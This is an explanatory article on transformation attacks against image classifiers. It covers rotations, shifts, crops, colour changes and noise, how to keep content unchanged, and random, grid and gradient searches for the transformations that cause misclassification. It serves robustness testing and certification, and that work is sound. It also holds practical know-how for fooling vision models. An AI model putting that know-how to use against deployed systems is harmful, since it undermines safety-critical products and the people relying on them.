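# Fooling image classifiers with resizing, cropping, rotation and noise, and searching for the changes that work

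## What a transformation attack is

A transformation attack is a change to an image, such as a small rotation, shift, crop, resize or recolouring, chosen so that an image classifier mislabels it even though it still shows the same thing. An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". People study these attacks partly because someone might use them on purpose, and partly because ordinary cameras produce much the same changes by accident.

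### Classifier, loss and adversarial example

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) write the classifier as a function from that list to the numbers 1 to k, where k is the number of classes. The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions. Training sets the numbers inside these functions, called weights, using labelled examples. The last function produces one score per class, and Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the label as the class with the largest score. A standard final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

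A tester uses the loss to measure how close the model came to an error, which the predicted label alone does not show. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

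An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still label it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would make a network give a picture a different label, and found one for every sample they tried, on several networks. The choice of change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise found by the search with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left the attacked networks with no correct answers, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51 percent correct.

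Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, split the definition into two conditions: the classifier gives the altered image a different label from the original, and the two images look alike. Under the first condition, a change that corrects a wrong answer would count as a successful attack, so a careful tester starts from images that the model gets right and scores against the true label. The second condition has no exact meaning, because nobody has a formula for what people see, so every attack needs some stand-in for "looks alike". The choice of stand-in separates a transformation attack from the more common attack by pixel noise.

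### The attack as a search

Take rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues rotate the picture by an angle θ around its centre and then move it by δu pixels sideways and δv pixels vertically, so that the pixel at position (u, v) goes to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

The new positions seldom land exactly on the pixel grid. Interpolation, the rule for computing a pixel's value from the original pixels around it, fills in the values. The three numbers θ, δu and δv are the transformation parameters. Write them together as t, write T(x; t) for the transformed version of image x, y for the correct label, L for the loss and S for the allowed range, that is, the limits within which the tester lets the parameters vary. The attack is then the problem

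$$\max_{t \in S} \; L\big(T(x;t),\, y\big).$$

The attack searches all the permitted transformations of a picture for the one on which the model does worst. Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 30 degrees of rotation either way and shifts of roughly a tenth of the image size, which is 3 pixels for a digit image 28 pixels wide. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, uses six parameters instead of three, adding horizontal scale, vertical scale and shear. Together these cover the affine transformations, which keep parallel lines parallel. He also requires S to contain the setting that leaves the image unchanged. This guarantees that the model never does better on the worst case than on the untouched image, so if a test reports higher accuracy under attack than without it, the test either left out that setting or searched badly.

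The tester cares about whether the classifier makes an error, and the loss is only a substitute for that. Suppose there are three classes. One transformation leaves the correct class with probability 0.40 and the other two with 0.30 each, so the loss is 0.92 but the answer is still right. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and a rival 0.55, so the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the answer is wrong. Barbany Mayor therefore ranks any transformation that causes an error above any that does not, and uses the loss to break ties.

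Finding a transformation that fools the model proves the model has a weakness. When a search finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor, and much of the skill in this kind of testing is in telling which.

How an attacker can search depends on their access to the system. In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and says this generous assumption is studied because it tests the system against the worst adversary. In practice, the weights are the most valuable part of that knowledge because they let the tester compute gradients, which show which way to change each number to raise the loss. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Each run of the model on an altered image is one query, which may return a full set of confidences or only a label.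 With only a label, the tester cannot compute the loss and can only count errors. NIST also describes a range of grey-box cases in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights.

Authors use "black-box" in different ways. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, reserve it for an attacker with no knowledge of the classifier or its training data, while NIST's definition allows query access. To judge a published result, readers need to know how many queries the attack used, which could be zero or many thousands, and whether it was untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker needs one particular wrong label.

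### Why a limit on pixel change does not fit

The usual adversarial attack adds noise to the pixels and accepts the result if the noise is small. Size here means an lp-norm. For a list of pixel differences d, the norm is

$$\|d\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |d_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and three versions are in common use. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. L0, by convention, counts how many pixels changed. A tester picks a limit ε and calls the altered picture a fair adversarial example if the norm stays below it.

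A small striped picture shows what goes wrong when the picture moves. Let it be 6 pixels by 6, with vertical stripes one pixel wide, white (1) and black (0). Shift it one pixel to the right and fill the empty column on the left with black. Every row behaves the same way:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
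| Plain grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shifted picture looks like the same set of stripes, but all 36 pixels have changed by the full range from black to white. L0 is therefore 36, L∞ is 1 and L2 is √36 = 6, the largest distances possible for a picture of this size. A plain grey square is only half as far from the original in L∞ (0.5) and L2 (3). No value of ε is useful here, because a limit loose enough to allow the shift would allow every possible 6-by-6 picture.

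The problem is milder in photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but it remains. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about one-pixel shifts of ordinary images. Barbany Mayor plotted the L2 and L∞ distances for one handwritten digit as he moved it around, and neither stayed near zero for small shifts, as a measure that matched human judgement would. Conversely, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the change is very small in norm. Engstrom and colleagues, however, accept that two images look alike once they are close enough in some norm. The two positions are compatible if "close enough" is strict, though how strict probably depends on the picture.

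Pixel noise and transformations are therefore separate threats for a tester, and *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also classes them separately. Withstanding every noise pattern up to some ε doesn't show that a model can withstand a shift that lies far outside that limit. Noise on a 299-by-299-pixel colour image also involves 268,203 separate numbers, while rotation and shift together involve only three, so a tester can try a whole grid of rotations and shifts but could never do the same for noise.

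### Asking for the smallest harmful transformation

*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures how far a picture has to be transformed before its label changes, instead of fixing an allowed range and looking for the worst case. This requires a single measure of distance. Degrees of rotation and pixels of movement can't be added together, and the L2 distance between the first and last pictures stops growing once the object no longer overlaps its old position, so a short slide and a long slide with a big rotation can get the same score. *Manitest* instead transforms the picture in many tiny steps, adds up the L2 change at each step, and uses the length of the shortest such route, called the geodesic distance. It then divides this length by the L2 norm of the image so that different pictures can be compared.

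The algorithm lays a grid over the transformation parameters and runs the classifier at each grid point, starting with those nearest the unaltered picture, until the label changes. The distance from the unaltered picture to that point is the picture's score, and the classifier's score is the average over many pictures. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network (the standard type of neural network for images) with 0.7 percent test error scored 1.7 for shifts, while a classifier of a different design with 0.8 percent error scored 2.1. So two models with similar accuracy can differ in how much movement they tolerate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, adding a third layer to a network cut the error only from 25.0 to 22.7 percent but raised the score sharply. Even for the three-layer network, the smallest combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changed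 the label was hardly visible in pictures with an average score or below.

The grid was coarse, with steps of half a pixel and nine degrees, and the computation needed for a grid search grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak, misclassifying more than one picture in five, but better classifiers have the same fault. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid search over rotations and shifts to reduce a network's accuracy to 3 percent, from a clean accuracy (the share correct on unaltered images) of 93 percent.

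### Three meanings of one phrase

Papers use "input transformation attack" for three different things, and a success rate means little until the reader knows which.

In a strict transformation attack, the rotation or crop alone causes the misclassification. The attacker adds no noise and can rotate, shift or scale the image only within set limits.

Other authors use the term for a way of making pixel noise, in which the attacker computes the noise on many resized or shifted copies of the picture. The finished image carries noise within an lp limit, but its content is not resized or shifted. The aim is to make the noise depend less on the quirks of one model, so that an adversarial example made on that model also fools others, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed transfer without this technique, but it was erratic. When they tested pairs of small digit classifiers,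 examples made on one produced error rates from 2 to 87 percent on the other.

The phrase can also refer to an image-scaling attack, which targets the step that shrinks a photograph before the model receives it. The picture looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture when downscaled. The classifier may then correctly label the image it receives, so retraining it would not fix the problem.

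### From Manitest to evolutionary search

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks on digits and CIFAR-10. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the slow outward search with steps that follow the gradient while staying among transformed versions of the picture. This let them test networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. At about the same time, Engstrom and colleagues went back to simple limits on angle and shift, and found that a few random tries often do better than gradients. Xiao and colleagues (2018) gave every pixel its own small displacement, together called a flow field. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) lists their work alongside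 ADef, an attack that deforms the picture in repeated steps. Barbany Mayor (2020) used evolution strategies, which alter the best transformation so far at random and keep the improvements. Genetic algorithms are similar, but they maintain a whole population of candidates and also recombine the better ones. Pixel noise is still the default, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, introduces adversarial examples as pictures at a very small norm distance from the original.

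### Who needs the tests

Manufacturers of safety-critical products have the clearest need for these tests. Huang and colleagues describe certification as showing an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that a product behaves correctly before anyone uses it, and they list robustness to altered inputs as an important requirement for neural networks. Proving that robustness mathematically soon takes too much computation as networks get larger, so manufacturers have to rely on testing. Developers who install a defence also need the tests, because NIST points out that most defences are supported only by evidence that they have worked in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

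These errors can also occur without an attacker. Kanbak and colleagues note that a geometric transformation can represent a change of viewpoint, and objects in real photographs are rarely centred. When Engstrom and colleagues applied one random rotation and shift to each CIFAR-10 picture, accuracy fell from 93 to 61 percent. That figure probably overstates the everyday risk, because few fixed cameras tilt by close to 30 degrees. But a camera may record the same object many times, and the model could misclassify any of those frames. Suppose that one in twenty of the small shifts that occur in practice fools the model on a given object, and that the camera records the object in 20 frames, each with its own independent shift. The chance of at least one wrong answer is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure would differ, and whether a single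 wrong frame matters depends on what the system does with it. Accuracy under random transformations from a realistic range is the right measure if accidents are the only concern, but a tester needs the worst-case accuracy if an attacker can choose the angle.

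## Choosing transformations that leave the content unchanged

A worst-case result depends on the allowed range of transformations as much as on the model. If the range is too narrow, the test misses errors that a slightly crooked camera would cause. If it is too wide, some altered pictures no longer match their labels, so the tester counts correct answers as errors. The code that moves the pixels can also introduce errors.

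### The affine matrix

Most geometric attacks stay within the affine transformations. Measure a pixel's position (x, y) from the centre of the picture. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, describe the transformation by six numbers, which send the pixel to

$$\begin{bmatrix}x'\\y'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}m_{00}&m_{01}\\m_{10}&m_{11}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}m_{02}\\m_{12}\end{bmatrix}.$$

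With m₀₀ and m₁₁ at 1 and the rest at 0, the picture stays the same. The entries m₀₂ and m₁₂ shift the picture, while m₀₀ and m₁₁ stretch its width and height. The entry m₀₁ shears it. At 0.1, every row slides sideways by a tenth of its distance from the middle row, so an upright rectangle leans. A rotation sets m₀₀, m₀₁, m₁₀ and m₁₁ to the cosines and sines in the rotation formula given earlier.

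Many programs measure pixel coordinates from the top-left corner, so a rotation matrix applied to those coordinates turns the picture around that corner instead of its centre. This adds an unintended shift. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a typical input size for ImageNet classifiers, a 3-degree turn moves the centre by about 8 pixels.

When the rotation is around the centre, a point at distance r from it moves by 2r sin(θ/2). The corners of a 224-pixel picture lie about 158 pixels out, which gives the following movements in pixels:

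| Change | Centre | Middle of right edge | Corner | Share of frame left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-degree turn | 0 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 2.5% |
| 30-degree turn | 0 | 58 | 82 | 15.5% |
| 5% sideways shift | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 5% |
| 10% enlargement | 0 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 0% |
| Sideways shear of 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 2.5% |

A 30-degree rotation moves the corners of an image a long way, but it moves the sides of a 60-pixel-wide object in the middle by only about 16 pixels. Under any affine transformation, one of the image's corners moves farthest, so limiting how far the four corners move limits how far every pixel moves. This limit alone doesn't guarantee that the content stays the same, since a 5 percent shift can push a small object near the edge out of the frame.

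### Crop-and-resize

Crop-and-resize cuts a rectangle out of the picture and enlarges it to the full input size. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) sets out the version common in training. For a picture W pixels wide and H high, the program draws an area fraction s and an aspect ratio r at random, cuts a rectangle of √(sWHr) by √(sWH/r) from anywhere in the picture, and resizes it to 224 by 224. On a 224-pixel picture, a crop of width w and height h centred at (c, d) amounts to the affine transformation

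$$x'=\tfrac{224}{w}(x-c),\qquad y'=\tfrac{224}{h}(y-d),$$

which combines a scaling and a shift, and distorts proportions if the crop isn't square.

*Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) lists the default settings as s from 0.08 to 1 and an aspect ratio from 3/4 to 4/3. When s is 0.08, a square crop from a 224-pixel picture is 63 pixels wide, and resizing it to 224 pixels multiplies the area of its contents by 12.5. These settings suit training, where an occasional bad example does little harm, but they are a poor choice for the range an attack is allowed to use. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) took 100 random crops of each validation image and found that 8 percent of the crops did not overlap the labelled object. *DeiT III* (2022) shows such crops, including one that misses the zebra in the original picture.

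An attack would select the crops that miss the object. If every picture had the same 8 percent chance of a miss, ten random tries would include at least one miss for 57 percent of pictures. The true share is lower, because large objects are hard to miss and small ones account for most of the misses, but the attack would still count many errors on crops with nothing to recognise. *DeiT III* describes a gentler method called simple random crop, which resizes the picture so that its shorter side matches the network's input size and then cuts the crop from the resized picture. This preserves proportions and keeps much more of the picture. If the dataset has boxes drawn around the objects, the tester can also require the whole labelled box to lie inside the crop.

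Cropping an image may change its correct label, even if the crop contains a clear object. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that a third show objects from more than one class. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If a crop leaves only the keyboard, the correct label becomes "keyboard".

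Volkov and colleagues also ran classifiers on tight crops around the largest object in each picture. The accuracy of EVA-02, the strongest model they tried, fell from 91.4 percent on whole pictures to 80.6 percent on the crops. Some of that fall probably reflects a real weakness, the model's dependence on surroundings. But the annotators also needed context to recognise some objects that were only a few dozen pixels across, so a tester can't assume that a cropped object is still identifiable.

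### Noise, colour and contrast

Additive noise changes the value of each pixel without moving it. The program adds a random number, usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each colour channel of each pixel, then clips the result to the valid range. In white areas, clipping removes the positive noise, so these areas become slightly darker on average.

Noise of this kind has one transformation parameter, σ, as long as the draw is random. If the tester tries many draws and keeps the most harmful one, they are again choosing individual pixel values, by random sampling instead of by gradient. A published result should therefore include the number of draws as well as σ.

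For colour, Chen and colleagues apply one linear rule to every pixel. If p is the list of a pixel's red, green and blue values, the new values are

$$p' = Ap + b,$$

where A is a 3-by-3 matrix and b a list of three numbers. Adding the same constant to all three colours changes the brightness, and multiplying all three by the same number changes the contrast. The full rule has twelve parameters.

They also divide the picture into groups of similarly coloured pixels and give each group its own rule. With 16 groups, the method has up to 192 parameters, and with one group per pixel it becomes ordinary pixel noise. "Colour transformation" can therefore mean anything from a uniform brightness change to an unrestricted pixel attack, so readers need to know how many groups the attacker used.

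### Interpolation

A program that rotates a picture usually works backwards: for each pixel of the new picture, it finds the point of the old one that should land there and interpolates a value. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four around the point. If the point lies a fraction a of the way to the right and a fraction b of the way down between them, the new value is

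$$(1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00}+a(1-b)\,p_{10}+(1-a)b\,p_{01}+ab\,p_{11}.$$

In the earlier picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a shift of a whole pixel leaves the stripes sharp, but a half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation destroys them. It averages each white pixel with a black neighbour, which turns the inside of the picture plain grey. Photographs lose less detail, but their fine texture blurs in the same way, and a classifier that relies on texture may fail because of the blur rather than the shift.

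Nearest-neighbour interpolation doesn't blur the image, but it makes straight edges jagged. After a 3-degree rotation, a horizontal edge becomes a staircase with a step about every 19 pixels. Rotating a 224-pixel picture by less than about a quarter of a degree changes nothing. The method also gives no useful gradient, because changing the angle slightly leaves most pixels the same. Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which let them compute gradients with respect to the angle and shift.

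A tester can easily check whether an error comes from moving the object or from interpolating the pixels. Shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, so the tester can compare a shift of 11 pixels with one of 11.5. For rotation, the tester can rotate the image by θ and then back by θ, which returns the object to upright but interpolates the image twice. If the model now misclassifies the image, the error comes from the resampling or the pixels lost at the border, not from the angle.

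### Filling the empty border

Rotations and shifts leave part of the frame empty, which the program has to fill. The usual fill is black, which Engstrom and colleagues used in their main experiments. It is invisible on handwritten digits with a black background, but rotating a photograph by 30 degrees leaves four black triangles that together cover 15.5 percent of the frame and add hard edges that weren't in the original.

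Reflecting the picture at its border avoids black edges but duplicates whatever is near the border, so a dog close to the side may gain an extra ear. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a model with one kind of fill and tested it with the other, accuracy dropped significantly. Choosing the fill at random for each training picture restored accuracy to roughly the better of the two results. A tester who doesn't know which fill the developers used may therefore be measuring the effect of mismatched fills.

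Placing a picture on a larger black canvas before moving it keeps any of it from being cut off. Engstrom and colleagues did this to rule out cropping as the cause of the errors, and their models still failed. However, padding can make the object smaller. A 224-pixel picture turned by 30 degrees needs a canvas 306 pixels wide, and shrinking that canvas back to 224 pixels makes the object 27 percent smaller. Engstrom and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training their models on padded pictures, but someone testing a finished model can't do that. The tester can still paint the black triangles that rotation leaves in the corners onto the unrotated picture and see whether they alone change the answer.

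Vision scientists have had the same problem with human observers, who can use the border as a clue. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) surrounded each photograph with mirrored copies, transformed the whole mosaic and cut out the middle. *RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024) showed its pictures in a soft-edged circle on a background of the average colour.

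### Chains of transformations

Attacks often apply several changes in a row. Write the first affine step as p → A₁p + t₁ and the second as p → A₂p + t₂. Together they give

$$p' = A_2A_1\,p + A_2t_1 + t_2.$$

The second matrix also acts on the first shift, so order matters. If a 224-pixel picture is shifted 11.2 pixels to the right and then turned by 30 degrees, its centre ends up 5.8 pixels from where it would be if the turn had come first. Order matters even more for colour changes, because of clipping. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightening a pixel of value 0.8 by 0.3 clips it to 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then leaves 0.7. In the opposite order, the pixel returns to 0.8. A colour change alters pixel values while an affine change alters their positions, and Chen and colleagues report similar results in either order.

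The formula also shows how to avoid needless blur. Rotating a picture by 3 degrees ten times softens it ten times, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again. Multiplying the ten rotation matrices first means the picture is resampled, and therefore softened, only once.

Limiting each step doesn't limit the total change from a chain of steps. Ten permitted 3-degree rotations in the same direction add up to 30 degrees, and sixty add up to 180. Five crops that each keep 90 percent of the area keep 59 percent in total. The solution is to multiply the matrices for all the steps and limit the total angle, scale and corner movement relative to the original image.

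*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), a tool that tests networks by repeatedly altering their inputs, uses a simpler method. It allows only one affine change per picture, however many times the picture is altered. It stores a reference copy with only that change applied. After any later change in brightness, contrast, blur or noise, it compares the picture with this copy, since their pixels still correspond. The picture passes if few pixels have changed, by any amount, or if many have changed but each only slightly.

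This stops the drift, but the "few pixels" rule can still let the content change. If "few" meant 10 percent, a tester could erase a patch 70 pixels square from a 224-pixel-square picture, enough to remove a small object. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, also limit each picture to one affine change, arguing that several together tend to produce meaningless pictures. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) mainly uses contrast, blur and brightness, because moving pixels might make a picture unrecognisable. This avoids the problem, but the search does not look for errors caused by rotation and shifting.

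### Pictures whose label really changes

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. Limiting each rotation to 30 degrees in either direction prevents this, but several rotations in a row may still produce it. Mirroring a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign, and changing the hue can make a red traffic light green. Chen and colleagues start some of their attacks from a picture that has been mirrored or rotated by 90 degrees. They argue that these changes preserve the content unless the picture contains something whose direction matters, such as a traffic sign. However, they also apply both changes to photographs of house numbers. Direction surely matters for digits, since a mirrored 2 can pass for a 5, so those results are hard to interpret.

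Other classes are fragile in less obvious ways. Volkov and colleagues marked objects that a person can identify only by reading text in the picture, because blur or mirroring could make the text unreadable while leaving the object's shape intact. They also had to separate two snake species that look almost identical to a non-expert. They found that about 12 percent of the original ImageNet labels were wrong, so a transformation could appear to fool the classifier when it had only changed a wrong answer that matched a wrong label.

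### Stating the condition and enforcing it

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched for chains of three or five changes to brightness, contrast, colour and similar properties. They state the missing condition precisely. Let O be an oracle, an ideal judge that always gives the label a person would give. A chain T preserves the content of picture x if

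$$O(T(x)) = O(x).$$

They concede that critics could fairly object that "we are not constraining the transformation tuples to be content-preserving" (a tuple is a chain of transformations). They rely instead on mild colour changes and short chains, and leave an explicit condition to future work.

In one of their own experiments, they attacked a face detector that found 88 percent of faces in unaltered pictures, each 64 pixels wide. The worst five-step chains of transformations cut that to 17 percent. The detector tended to fail when features such as the nose had faded or disappeared, so some of the failures may be pictures in which a person would also struggle to find a face. The experiment had no human check, so the number of such pictures is unknown. A search makes this problem worse than random testing would, because it selects whatever changes make the model fail, and changes that destroy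 the content do so reliably.

No program can compute O, so testers use three substitutes.

#### Fixed ranges

A fixed range is the simplest substitute and the easiest to reproduce. Engstrom and colleagues chose theirs to keep the pictures visually similar to the originals, while Ben Braiek and Khomh tuned each range by hand. Even simple limits need careful reading, because the shift of about a tenth that Engstrom and colleagues allow is only 24 pixels out of 299 on ImageNet, or 8 percent.

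Experiments on human vision give some guidance on which changes are safe. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues showed people an original image beside an altered copy and asked them to pick out the altered one. People were right three times out of four when the copy was rotated by 3.6 degrees, enlarged by 3 percent, or shifted by 0.23 degrees of visual angle, which is about 3 millimetres on a screen 80 centimetres away. Smaller changes are hard to notice, so they are safe for nearly any label. People immediately notice a 30-degree rotation, which is more than eight times the threshold, but they can still recognise the dog in the image.

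The thresholds are therefore too strict as limits on content, and they are also averages. In *RAID-Database*, 105 observers made over 20,000 comparisons of altered photographs, choosing which of two pairs differed more. Rotation was more visible in pictures with a clear horizon, and noise in pictures with flat areas. Each additional 2 degrees of rotation looked like about the same amount of change, whereas additional noise was less noticeable in pictures that were already very noisy. A fixed range thus allows much more visible changes in some pictures than in others.

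#### Similarity scores

A similarity score compares the altered picture with the original and rejects it below some threshold. Chen and colleagues and Ben Braiek and Khomh both use SSIM, the structural similarity index. For two matching windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1)(2\sigma_{12}+c_2)}{(\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1)(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2)},$$

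where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

If we treat the whole picture of stripes as one window, the original and the copy shifted by one pixel have the same mean, 0.5, and the same variance, 0.25. But wherever one is white the other is black, so the covariance is −0.25 and the SSIM score is almost −1, the lowest possible. Plain grey scores about 0. SSIM therefore has the same fault as lp-norms, because it ranks plain grey as closer to the stripes than the same stripes moved by one pixel.

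The effect is milder on real pictures but still large enough to matter. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial examples made by affine changes alone had a mean SSIM of 0.64, against 0.94 for colour changes with 16 groups. When they optimised both together with SSIM as the quality measure, the affine part shrank to almost zero. Yet their attacks that started from a quarter turn scored 0.97, presumably because they compared the result with the turned picture rather than the original. If so, the score left out the effect of the turn, which was the step most likely to change the label.

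Newer scores built on neural networks have the same weakness. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested four of them, along with SSIM and plain pixel distance, and measured how far a picture had to rotate before each score reached the level at which people notice a difference. On ImageNet photographs, all six reached that level between 0.11 and 0.22 degrees, while people notice a rotation only at 3.6 degrees. None of the scores matched people across all the transformations. A threshold strict enough to catch damaged content would probably reject many harmless rotations, so these scores suit noise and colour changes better than movement.

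#### Asking people

Human labelling comes closest to the oracle, but the result depends on what people are asked. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether pictures had pixel noise. That measures whether people notice the attack, and they can notice it and still know what the picture shows. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) had five annotators vote on whether two pictures showed the "same item". That question is closer, but seeing the original helps the annotator. Someone shown a 6 beside its upside-down copy could reasonably answer yes, although the label has changed from 6 to 9.

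*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) has a better design. Three annotators judged each of 5,400 attacked pictures without seeing the model's answer or the expected label. They chose the main subject from four categories in random order, which included the true one, the one the attacker wanted, and two others. They picked the true category between 99.74 and 99.93 percent of the time. Including the attacker's category is important because it lets annotators agree with the classifier. A "cannot tell" option would have made the check stricter, since a person can guess the subject of a ruined picture by eliminating some of the four choices. The same method can be used to check geometric attacks, but the percentages don't apply to them because these pictures were generated, not rotated or cropped photographs.

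The main obstacle to having people check every picture is cost. *RotBench* (2025), which tests whether AI models can tell how far a picture has been turned, needed people to judge each picture in four orientations. This was too expensive for its large set, so it measured human performance on 50 pictures instead. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reduces the work by filtering the pictures first. It generated 24,000 pictures with added snow or in a cartoon style, and used CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, to set aside the clear cases. Two annotators then had only 2,700 hard ones to label. However, CLIP is itself a neural network and may make the same mistakes as the classifier being tested.

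Content can also fade gradually, so no single limit separates intact pictures from ruined ones. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) lowers the confidence in a training label as a transformation gets stronger, based on data on human vision and the accuracy of a stand-in model. The method helped when one kind of transformation dominated but helped less when several were combined, so it offers little help with chains of transformations.

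For a test of moderate size, people need to check only a sample of the successful attacks. The sample has to come from the successes because random transformations from the same range would change the content less often than the ones the search selected. If people label 300 randomly chosen successes and find none whose content has changed, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below about 1 percent. If they find 30, roughly a tenth of the reported errors aren't errors, and the range needs to be narrower before anyone draws conclusions about the model.

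## Searching by random tries, by grid and by gradient

After fixing the allowed range, the tester searches it for the transformation on which the model does worst. Rotation and shift together have only three parameters, so simple searches are practical. The tester can try settings at random, work through a grid of settings, or follow the gradient of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues ran all three searches on the same models. The gradient search, which is the standard way to find pixel noise that fools a model, found the fewest errors.

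### The three procedures

In a worst-of-k search, the tester draws k settings at random from the allowed range, runs the model on each altered picture and keeps the one on which the model does worst. This takes k queries and needs only the model's output. The predicted label alone is enough to compute robust accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under the worst change the search found.

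A grid search takes evenly spaced values of each parameter and runs the model on every combination. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles, 2 degrees apart, with 5 sideways shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 queries per picture. The shifts were 1.5 pixels apart on small pictures and 12 pixels on ImageNet. The grid's middle point is the unaltered picture, which worst-of-k leaves out unless the tester adds it to the draws.

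Both searches can stop at the first error if the tester only wants to know whether one exists. Testing a fragile model therefore takes few queries, while testing a robust one takes the full number.

A gradient search starts from a random setting t and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss:

$$t \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(t + \eta\,\nabla_t L(T(x;t),y)\big).$$

Here η is the step size, and Π_S puts any parameter that has left the allowed range back at the nearest limit. The gradient comes from the chain rule. For the angle, with x′ᵢ as the value of pixel i in the altered picture, it is

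$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor is the effect of each pixel on the loss, which requires the model's weights to compute. The second is the effect of the angle on each pixel, which follows from the interpolation formula. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, each 1 percent of the parameter range. Every step needs a run of the model and a backward pass that takes at least as much computing as the run, so the whole search takes about 40 times as much computing as ten random tries. A tester who sees confidences but not weights could estimate the gradient by slightly changing each parameter in turn, which takes at least three extra queries per step.

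### What the searches found

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two residual networks (ResNets, a common design for deep convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each model was trained in the usual way for its dataset. The table gives the percentage of test images each model still classified correctly under rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the picture.

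| Search | Queries per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 1 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 200, plus backward passes | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid | 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On ImageNet, gradient search alone gives a robust accuracy of 63 percent, twice the figure from grid search. Ten random tries come much closer to the grid search result with a small fraction of the computation. The 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy barely more than a single random transformation did on ImageNet, and slightly less on CIFAR-10.

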